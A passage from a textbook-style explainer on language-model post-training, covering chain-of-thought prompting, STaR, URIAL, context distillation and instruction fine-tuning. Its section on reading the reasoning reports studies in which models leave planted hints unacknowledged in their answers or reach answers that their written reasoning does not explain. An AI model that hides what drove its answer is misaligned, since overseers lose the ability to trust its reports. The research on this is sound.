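Here aᵢ is the answer at the end of chain i, and the indicator 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if that answer equals a and 0 otherwise. The vote does not take into account the reasoning that led to each answer. PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% with one greedily decoded chain to 74.4% with voting. The accuracy of UL2, a model with 20 billion weights, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

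Voting works if correct chains agree with each other more than incorrect ones do. If each chain is right with probability 0.6 and all the wrong chains give the same answer, a vote among five independent chains is right with probability 0.68. If each chain is right with probability 0.4, the vote is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single chain. But if the wrong chains split evenly among three answers, each wrong answer has probability 0.2, and the correct answer wins with enough samples.

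Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to its chain, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than an unweighted vote, because the model gave its correct and incorrect chains similar probabilities. Voting requires the model to generate 40 times as much text, and it can't be applied directly to essays or advice because it needs answers that can match exactly.

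### Why writing the steps helps

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If the model writes the answer first, it has to do all the arithmetic in the passes before that answer. Each token of reasoning adds another pass and becomes part of the context for later tokens. Once the model has written "23 − 20 = 3", it only has to add 3 and 6.

For a problem x, a chain r and an answer y, the probability of the answer is

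p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

The model samples a chain of reasoning steps and then an answer that depends on them. Suppose a model gets a single step right 95% of the time but a two-step problem right only 40% of the time when it answers immediately. If it writes out both steps, its chance of getting both right is 0.95² ≈ 0.90. Errors still accumulate, and the chance of getting eight steps right falls to about 0.66.

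Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra passes are enough. They had LaMDA write dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation the problem required. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% for ordinary prompting and 14.3% for chains of thought, so the content of the steps matters. Their position matters too, since putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%. This also suggests that the chain does more than activate relevant knowledge. The dots are weak evidence about what a model could learn to do with extra passes, because nobody had trained LaMDA to use them.

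A model that gives its answer before reasoning can stick with that answer even after working out the correct one. In an example from Pushkin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked how much water is in a mixture of two drinks. It opened with 16 litres, correctly worked out 15 partway through, and then went back to 16.

Longer chains are not always better. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to skip steps or to show them all, and found the fewest errors at an intermediate length. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and Patel (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, also did best at an intermediate length. The model tended to return to approaches it had already explored.

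Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), increasing the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 raised its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. An average can rise like this even if the extra reasoning leads to worse answers on some problems.

### Where it makes little difference

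In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chains of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with reasoning. Direct answers use much less computation, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for example by combining direct answers to several prompts.

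Their own experiments with 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Accuracy rose by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K but hardly changed on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning, which turns a problem into equations or formal statements, from carrying out the plan. Chains of thought mostly helped with carrying out the plan, but an ordinary solver program did that even better. A developer whose task is mainly calculation may therefore get better results by giving the model a calculator or a solver.

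These findings all concern prompting in models from 2024 or earlier. They do not show that training a model to reason is useless outside mathematics, and Sprague and colleagues suggested heavier fine-tuning for reasoning as a way forward.

### Telling a reasoning model to reason

Many later models write out steps without being told to. Pushkin and colleagues gave GSM8K to three small models from 2024. Mathstral had specialised training in mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 was a general model with strong reasoning results, and Llama 3.1 was a general model without that emphasis. For the last two columns, a follow-up prompt extracted the final answer:

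| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples from the dataset | Eight of the model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 73.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 86.4 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 75.8 |

The added sentence still helped all three models, but by 14.1 points for Llama and only 2.3 for each of the others. Examples written by people lowered Mathstral's score by over ten points, while its own solutions barely lowered it. The loss seems to come more from the unfamiliar style than from the presence of examples. Qwen's loss here is about two points. Pushkin and colleagues emphasise a loss of about five, but they measured it with prompts that also specified an answer format.

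These models write short solutions. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and its successors produce much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. The Decoder reported that OpenAI told users to avoid "think step by step" with them. In its later guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI softened this advice, recommending against step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters.

Published tests do not settle whether such guidance hurts. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's researchers feared worked examples would impair reasoning models, but argues that examples improve these models and reduce overthinking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave nine models a four-step procedure for planning experiments, and all nine scored higher on how well they reasoned about predictions. It was unclear whether their accuracy in identifying the right system improved or stayed the same, so a prompt can make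 reasoning look better without clearly improving results.

### From prompt to training data

To build the habit of reasoning into the weights, developers need chains to train on, and paying people to write thousands of them is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write its own. Their procedure starts with a pretrained model, a large set of problems with known answers, and about ten examples with reasoning:

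1. The model writes a chain and an answer for every problem, with the examples in its prompt.
2. The software discards every chain that ends in a wrong answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the software adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asks for a chain again. It keeps the chains that reach the correct answer, and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the chains they kept, and use the result to start the next round.

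Without the third step, the model would learn nothing from problems it can't yet solve. Zelikman and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. This was 12.5 points more than it scored when fine-tuned on the answers alone, and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. With only examples in the prompt, GPT-J had solved under 1% of two-digit sums, but after 16 rounds of the procedure it solved 89.5% of sums of up to five digits.

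Discarding wrong chains amounts to a simple form of reinforcement learning. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the policy gradient for a problem is

∇J = E[1(ŷ = y) ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x)]

where r̂ and ŷ are the sampled chain and answer, and y is the known answer. A wrong answer multiplies its term by zero, which has the same effect as throwing the chain away. Later developers trained on such rewards directly, including DeepSeek, whose *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The section on reinforcement learning covers these verifiable rewards.

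A filter that checks only the answer also lets bad reasoning through. Wei and colleagues give a problem with 36 penguins, of which a third go swimming and another third go to eat. LaMDA calculated that 12 were swimming and 12 were eating, then answered that 12 were left without doing the subtraction. The answer is correct, so STaR would train on that chain. A random guess among five answer choices would also pass one time in five. The hinted chains are also a concern because they work backwards from a known answer, while the training data presents them as if they had led to it.

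### Reading the reasoning

Visible steps make a model's answers easier to check. The middle-sized PaLM's chain about the wire, for example, shows that the model never converted feet to inches. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and found that 46% were correct except for one mistake, such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

This kind of checking relies on the chain being faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours an option other than the model's first answer. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain reflects the hint's influence.

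Earlier work had found that reasoning models often fail to acknowledge such hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) counted acknowledgements separately in a model's thinking, the long chain of reasoning it writes first, and in its answer to the user. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning chains but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. Someone who saw only these models' answers would almost never learn that there had been a hint.

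The overall rates are less certain because they depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In the same study, one automated judge rated 69.7% of cases faithful, while another method rated 82.6% faithful. The two differed by 43 percentage points on hints that test sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes a chain unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead, since a chain may name a hint that had no influence. Its experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion weights. But an unmentioned influence is a problem for someone supervising a model, even if every step in the chain is accurate.

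*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates at each step how the model's attempt will turn out, rather than judging the reasoning by its wording. A step counts as consequential if it durably changes that estimate by at least 0.1. Without a cue, Qwen3-1.7B usually wrote at least one such step, and it gave the answer the cue would have suggested 37% of the time. With the cue, it gave that answer 95% of the time, and in most cases no step was consequential, including any that mentioned the cue, so the outcome was largely fixed before the reasoning began. This is only one very small model, but it shows that a chain of reasoning can acknowledge a cue and still contribute little to the answer.

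The paper predicts the same for easy questions, which the model can answer without its chain. A chain is more likely to be informative on a long calculation, because the model needs the intermediate results it has written. A reviewer can check those results one by one, but has much less to check when a model gives a quick opinion and a fluent argument for it.

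## Getting assistant behaviour from a prompt and storing it in the weights

A fixed prompt can make a base model act as an assistant across many tasks. If the prompt contains several conversations in which an assistant answers questions politely and in full, the most likely continuation of the next question is another such answer. Researchers call this method in-context alignment, and it requires no further training. Context distillation trains the model's weights so that it behaves this way without the prompt.

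### Fourteen invented conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tried to use a prompt to make a language model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations with such an assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and put them before whatever the user typed. The conversations also made it possible to detect the end of an answer, because a model that had picked up the pattern would next write the label for the human's turn, and the software cut the text off there.

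To test the prompt, the researchers wrote about 200 comparisons between a better and a worse response. Models of up to 52 billion weights picked the better response more often with the prompt than without it, and larger models generally did better. This was also true of the comparisons about harm, although none of the 14 conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a harmful request.

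The prompt also reduced toxicity when models completed sentences taken from the web, but some of the improvement may come from explicitly asking the prompted model to finish the sentence in a non-toxic way. The plain model received only the beginning of the sentence, without that request.

On Python programming tests, the prompt made small models worse and the two largest better. Askell and colleagues concluded that prompting is a workable baseline but did not expect it to produce fully aligned behaviour. They worried that a prompted model would imitate how honest people write without being accurate about itself, for example by implying that it could book a flight.

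### URIAL

Two years later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, made a stronger claim for a much shorter prompt. They had found that base models and their tuned versions mostly rank the same next token first, and asked how much of the tuning a prompt could replace. Their prompt, URIAL, has 1,011 tokens. It lists rules for a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with answers. The questions are about how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and types of renewable energy.

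The answers follow the style of ChatGPT. They open with a greeting, use numbered points where the question allows, and close with a friendly summary or reminder. The answer about torture is a refusal, with an expression of sympathy and a suggestion to report the theft.

Lin and colleagues assembled 1,000 instructions and had OpenAI's models grade the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, and for Meta's own tuned version:

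| Model and prompt | Average of six grades | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, question in a template | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Base model, plainly written examples | 3.18 | 1.97 |
| Base model, examples similar to the question | 3.72 | 2.17 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Tuned model | 4.47 | 5.00 |

URIAL did better than examples retrieved for each question from a collection of 800,000, though more than half of its lead came from the safety grade. With stronger base models, it scored higher than the tuned versions, 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70B. Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that tuning mainly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. They still expected tuning to be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

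The rules in URIAL's prompt call for safe, well-structured and detailed answers in an engaging tone, and the grading measures nearly the same qualities. People who compared pairs of responses agreed with the automated grades 87.8% of the time, so the scores do reflect what readers liked. They are weaker evidence of whether the model can do difficult work.

### A harder test

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more base models and on MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8% of the instructions in Lin and colleagues' test. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, including coding, mathematics, writing and role-play. Each question has a follow-up, which the model answers with the first exchange in its context. GPT-4 marks every answer from 1 to 10, and each turn's score is the average over all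 the questions.

| Base model | URIAL: 1st turn | 2nd turn | Average | Tuned model: 1st turn | 2nd turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.11 | 7.37 | 7.03 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 6.67 | 7.31 | 6.39 | 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.27 | 8.06 | 7.21 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 6.40 | 8.96 | 8.51 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 6.50 | 8.96 | 9.03 | 8.99 |

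The first two rows are models from the original study, and URIAL still scores higher there on the first turn. It scores lower everywhere else in the table. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the first-turn score of the 70-billion-weight tuned model rose by 1.59 points, while that of the base model with URIAL rose by 0.10. Either Meta's post-training had improved in ways that three examples can't reproduce, or the examples happen to suit the older models. Zhao and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since examples that helped one base model did not reliably help another.

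The gap for Llama-3-70B is larger on the follow-up questions (3.42 points) than on the opening questions (1.25). Lin and colleagues based their claim that URIAL handles longer conversations on a case study, and all three examples in URIAL's prompt stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each example, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead left the original three unchanged and added three two-turn examples under a separate heading, it rose to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

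### How much of it is the prompt?

Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding along with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 the same settings and no prompt. It scored 6.61 in the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. (The same unprompted model gets 6.52 elsewhere in the paper, so differences of about 0.1 mean little.)

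This is surprising given GPT-3's lists of further exercises, but if answering is even slightly more likely than the other continuations, greedy decoding will produce an answer every time. Sampling will often produce something else. It also picks an unlikely token now and then, and the model has to continue from it. The base model's scores depended heavily on temperature, while the tuned model's hardly changed. So one effect of tuning is to make good answers likely enough that random sampling still produces them.

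The examples do help. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Without examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of these comparisons, after an adjustment for length. One good example raised this to 12.0%, and ten raised it to 14.9%. The low win rate without examples is compatible with a respectable mark out of ten, because a decent answer can still lose to a better one nearly every time.

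Removing the parts of URIAL one by one showed that the examples mattered and the written rules did not. With or without the rules, the MT-Bench scores were about the same. Zhao and colleagues then changed how the questions and answers in the prompt fit together. The first-turn scores below are for the three URIAL examples, and for those three plus three more that the researchers had selected:

| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, 3 examples | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 | Mistral-7B-v0.2, 6 | Llama-3.1-8B, 6 |
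|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Answers swapped among the examples | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |

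Min and colleagues had found that random labels in classification examples do little harm. Here, examples with mismatched answers usually led to worse results than no examples, and adding more of them usually made the results worse. A likely reason is that a wrong topic label is still a topic label, so the prompt still shows what an answer looks like. An essay on solar power under a question about a murder suspect suggests that answers in this document have nothing to do with the questions. Three answers without questions worked almost as well as the complete examples, which fits the idea that a prompt this short mainly conveys a style.

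### More examples, or a little training

Zhao and colleagues tested whether prompts with up to two hundred examples worked better than prompts with three. They drew the examples at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4-Turbo. First-turn scores rose until the prompt had somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. With more than 100, Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. Second-turn scores fell as the number of examples grew, eventually dropping below those of the base model with no prompt.

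Selecting examples carefully worked better than simply adding more. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the best, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more rounds raised it to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27. Because they chose the examples by their MT-Bench results, some of this gain reflects fitting the test. The same additions helped less consistently on AlpacaEval.

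A developer with a few dozen good examples can put them in the prompt or use them to fine-tune the model. Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches. They fine-tuned both base models on as few as 3 and as many as 4,000 SkillMix examples, and compared the results with prompts of up to 50 examples for Mistral and 250 for Llama, the most that would fit.

In the first turn, Mistral did equally well with prompting and fine-tuning for up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving with more. Llama did better with prompting when there were 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompts with 20 or 30. In the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models. The fine-tuned Mistral almost reached the second-turn score of the official tuned version, even though its training examples, like those in the prompts, contained no follow-up questions.

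Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prompted model sticks too closely to the style of its examples. They compared next-token probabilities on 25 SkillMix answers. Adding URIAL to the prompt changed the base Mistral model's probabilities only for the first few tokens. After that, the answer so far provided enough context, and the KL divergence between the model with and without URIAL fell to about zero. Fine-tuning on just three examples changed the probabilities throughout the answer.

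With both methods, examples from a less carefully made dataset gave clearly lower scores. These experiments used 2024 base models with 7 and 8 billion weights, so the crossover points may differ for larger models. Prompting is of little use for a model that is already an assistant. For example, URIAL lowered the first-turn score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from 7.92 to 7.58.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

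Even a prompt that works has to be included with every query, and it takes up space in the model's context window. Askell and colleagues' models had a context window of 8,192 tokens. Lin and colleagues put the length of a 14-example prompt that Anthropic used the following year at about 7,000 tokens.

Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from putting the prompt in its context. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists exist, so it will continue one if it sees the beginning, but it has no reason to start with 64.

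Context distillation trains the model on the effect of the prompt instead. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. The developer collects inputs x, such as users' questions. They don't need answers.
2. The original model p, called the teacher, reads the prompt c and then x, and writes an answer.
3. At each token of the answer, the software records the probabilities that the teacher gives to the possible next tokens.
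4. A copy of the model q, called the student, reads x and the same answer up to that token, but not c. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The developer deploys the student and drops the prompt.

The loss is the KL divergence of the teacher with the prompt from the student without it, where y stands for the possible outputs:

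KL(p(·|c, x) ‖ q(·|x)) = Σ_y p(y|c, x) ln( p(y|c, x) / q(y|x) )

Suppose there are only two tokens, one that begins an answer and one that begins another request. With the prompt, the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The student starts at 0.4 and 0.6. The loss is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.730 − 0.179 ≈ 0.55 nats.

The slope of this loss with respect to each token's raw score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.5 for the first token and +0.5 for the second. If the training algorithm changes the scores directly with a step size of 1, it raises the first score by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5. The student's probability of answering then rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and the loss drops to 0.17. A second step brings the probability to 0.75 and the loss to 0.07.

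Once the student's probability reaches 0.9, the same as the teacher's, training no longer pushes it higher. The student will then begin another request one time in ten, as the teacher does, because the loss rewards only matching the prompted model. If a poor prompt makes the teacher behave badly, the student therefore learns to behave badly too.

### Two early versions

Askell and colleagues, who introduced the name, used a variant of this procedure. They compared the two sets of probabilities on text from a large corpus, such as the original pretraining data, rather than on the prompted model's answers. The distilled models behaved much like the prompted ones on many of the tests, including toxicity. Contractors who chatted with both preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which the researchers regarded as weak evidence that the distilled version was slightly worse.

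*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) followed the steps above. Fine-tuning the student only on the tokens the teacher wrote gives the same result on average, but with more noise, since in the example above one answer in ten would push the student the wrong way. Full distributions avoid this noise, but storing a probability for each of 50,000 or more tokens at every position takes too much memory, so the paper approximated each distribution with 100 sampled tokens.

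Their teacher was an 11-billion-weight model that they had already trained to follow instructions. For each of ten tasks, the teacher received a description, two good examples and two bad ones along with the input, while the student received only the input. On a measure of overlap with reference answers, the teacher scored 43.4. The student scored 9.0 before distillation, because its input didn't specify the task. Afterwards it scored 34.7, closing three quarters of the gap, while processing about one-eleventh as many tokens as the teacher.

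The method can also train a student to answer without a chain of thought. The teacher adds two eight-digit numbers step by step, the steps are deleted, and the student learns to write the sum directly. STaR, by contrast, trains on the steps. Distilling several prompts into the same student can also store more examples than a context window can hold.

### Written policies

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in late 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, applying the same idea to safety rules. To make the training data, OpenAI puts a written policy in the model's prompt. The model reasons about a user's request, cites the rules that apply and then answers. A second model that also has the policy grades the results, and only good ones go into the dataset. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, before training it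 further with reinforcement learning.

Unlike Snell and colleagues' method, this one keeps the reasoning in the training data, so the model learns to recall the relevant rules in its chain of thought before it answers. It also uses a grader to discard poor results, so the trained model can do better than the prompted one did on average. How well it does depends partly on the grader, which is itself a model applying the policy.

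### Training on the student's own answers

In the procedure above, the student trains only on answers that the teacher wrote, but once deployed it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake early in an answer, the text it has to continue is unlike any in its training data, and it may drift further from that data.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore train the student on its own answers. The student answers without the prompt, and the teacher, which has the prompt, supplies its probabilities for every token of the answer. Training a model on its own current output is called on-policy training. The method builds on earlier work in which small models learned from larger ones in this way, and several other groups published related methods in 2026. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same loss.

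The divergence now runs in the other direction, from student to teacher:

KL(q(·|x) ‖ p(·|c, x))

In the two-token example, the reversed loss starts at 0.75 nats instead of 0.55. Both losses reach zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters mainly when the student can't do that. The original loss is high if the student gives a low probability to anything the teacher might write, which leads a weak student to spread its probability too widely. The reversed loss is high if the student writes things the teacher would hardly ever write, so the student concentrates on the teacher's most likely answers.

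Ye and colleagues distilled one system prompt for medical multiple-choice questions and another for recognising hateful or otherwise unsafe statements. The models had already been through post-training. Accuracy in percent was:

| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
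| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Each test had 500 questions, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about two points, and several of the differences between the last two columns may be due to chance. More surprisingly, both kinds of student scored higher than the prompted model they were trained to imitate. Training on questions from the same datasets may have made the students apply the prompt more consistently, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

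On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. When a 3-billion-weight Qwen model learned the safety prompt from a larger teacher, on-policy training preserved its accuracy on medical questions, while ordinary distillation left it about four points lower. The teacher has to stay fixed, or at least change slowly. When the student's constantly changing weights also served as the teacher, accuracy on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, was 18.8% instead of 53.9%.

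A model can also write the context itself. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems and write down general lessons from them, without telling it which solutions were right. With the lessons in its prompt, its accuracy on new problems rose from 75.0% to 77.6%, and distilling the lessons into its weights raised accuracy to 79.7%. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers saved the model every two training steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy.

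### What the developer gains and gives up

A distilled model needs no space in its context window for the instructions and no computation to process them, though caching a fixed prompt already saves some of that computation. The more important gain is probably that the behaviour persists even when the person running the model supplies no prompt.

The drawback of storing behaviour in the weights is that the developer no longer has a text that anyone can read and edit. With URIAL, the developer can remove a rule by deleting a line from the prompt, and the change applies to the next query. Once a rule is in the weights, a new prompt may override it in a given conversation, but to remove it the developer has to train the model again and check what else the training changed.

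Snell and colleagues tried such a replacement by teaching a model to perform four tasks in response to four numbered labels, then shuffling the labels and distilling again. At first, each label appeared only with inputs from its own task. The model reached 68% accuracy with the right label but also 61% with a wrong one, so it was mostly identifying the task from the input and ignoring the label. The new instruction replaced the old one only when the researchers mixed inputs from all four tasks under every label, which removed that shortcut. Accuracy was then 70% with the right label and 16% with a wrong one.

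## Fine-tuning on instructions and demonstrated answers

Context distillation needs a prompt that already produces the behaviour a developer wants. If no prompt does, the developer can collect the desired answers and train the model on them. This is called instruction fine-tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### Collecting requests and writing answers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected requests from customers and contractors. Customers had typed theirs into a test page for earlier versions of the model. The researchers dropped near-duplicates, kept at most 200 requests per customer and filtered out personal information. The contractors made up their own tasks, wrote instructions with several solved examples, and wrote requests to match the plans people had described when joining OpenAI's waiting list.

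Contractors also wrote the answers. OpenAI asked them to work out what the person wanted, including unstated wishes such as getting true information, and to skip requests that were too unclear. The training set had about 13,000 requests. Including those held back for validation, contractors wrote 12,845 requests and customers wrote 1,533.

### Marking who wrote what

A base model receives one stream of text, with nothing to separate the request from the answer. Developers add that separation with a chat template, which wraps every message in special tokens. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a common template in which each message starts with an opening marker and the name of a role, and ends with a closing marker:

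| Role named after the opening marker | Text up to the closing marker | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| system | Standing instructions from the developer, such as the date or a tone to adopt | No |
| user | The request | No |
| assistant | The answer | Yes, including the closing marker |

When someone uses the finished model, the software fills in the system and user messages and then adds an opening marker with the word "assistant". This makes an answer the most likely continuation. The model writes the answer and then the closing marker, where the software stops. Training on the closing marker teaches the model to end its answers, which GPT-2 rarely did.

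*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new token for the end of a turn instead of reusing the end-of-document marker, because the base model might already associate that marker with something else. Templates differ between model families, so the software running a model has to use the template the model was trained with.

The template also labels each instruction with its source, which a base model has to infer from the wording. The labels alone don't make a model rank a developer's instruction above a user's, but later training can use them to teach that ranking.

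### The masked loss

Training uses the same penalty as pretraining, but only on the answer. The software multiplies the penalty at each position t by a mask m_t, which is 1 for tokens of the answer and 0 for everything else:

L = −(Σ m_t ln p_θ(x_t | x_<t)) / (Σ m_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, and x_<t is all the text before it, including the request. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their penalties are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. These add up to 2.303, so the loss is 2.303/3 ≈ 0.77.

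Without the mask, the model would also learn to write requests, and these can easily account for most of the loss. If the request before this answer had seven tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, each would add 2.303 to the penalty, and seven eighths of the total would come from the request. In InstructGPT's data, the contractors' requests averaged 437 tokens and the answers to them 38, so over 90% of the tokens in an unmasked loss would have come from the requests.

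In a conversation with several exchanges, the mask always covers the user's messages. Developers can train on all of the assistant's answers or only on the last one. Training only on the last one is useful if the earlier answers are poor, since the model can read them as context without learning to imitate them.

This loss changes the model more strongly than the context distillation loss, which stops changing the student once it matches the teacher. A demonstration contains only the token its author wrote at each position, so the target probability for that token is effectively 1, and every pass over the data moves the model closer to that exact wording.

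Developers therefore take smaller steps than in pretraining. According to the RLHF Book, the peak learning rate for OLMo 2, an open model, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction fine-tuning. In one of the book's exercises, readers train the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 on about 10,000 examples. At first, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives short answers and stops.

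### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later pick one. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the data, and selected the final model by its reward-model score rather than by the more obvious measure, its loss on examples it hadn't trained on. That loss began to rise after one epoch, which normally means that the model is memorising its examples, but further training improved both people's ratings and the reward-model scores.

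Zhou and colleagues had the same problem with LIMA. They tracked perplexity, which is e raised to the mean loss, or about 2.2 in the example above. Perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers rose during training while the model's own answers improved. So they chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth epochs by reading the model's answers to 50 held-out requests.

One plausible explanation is that the loss measures how likely the model is to use the same words as a particular writer. Suppose two words would open an answer equally well, and the held-out answer uses the second. After one epoch, the model gives the first word a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.2. After several more epochs, it gives them 0.9 and 0.02. The loss on the held-out word has risen from 1.61 to 3.91, although the model now starts with a good word more often.

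A model that people will use directly may need a different amount of training from one that serves as a starting point for reinforcement learning. OpenAI started reinforcement learning from a separate model trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

### Turning public datasets into instructions

Most of the work in instruction fine-tuning goes into the data. Developers have used very different sources and amounts:

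| Dataset | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN (2021) | 62 public datasets | 1.2 million |
| T0++ (2021) | Public datasets | 96 million |
| Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) | About 1,600 public tasks | At least 3 million |
| Flan 2022 | 1,836 tasks | 15 million |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Contractors and customers | About 13,000 |
| Alpaca (2023) | Outputs of an OpenAI model | 52,000 |
| LIMA (2023) | Web forums and the researchers themselves | 1,000 |

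Sources disagree on the size of Super-NaturalInstructions. Mu gives over 3 million examples, and Jurafsky and Martin give 12 million.

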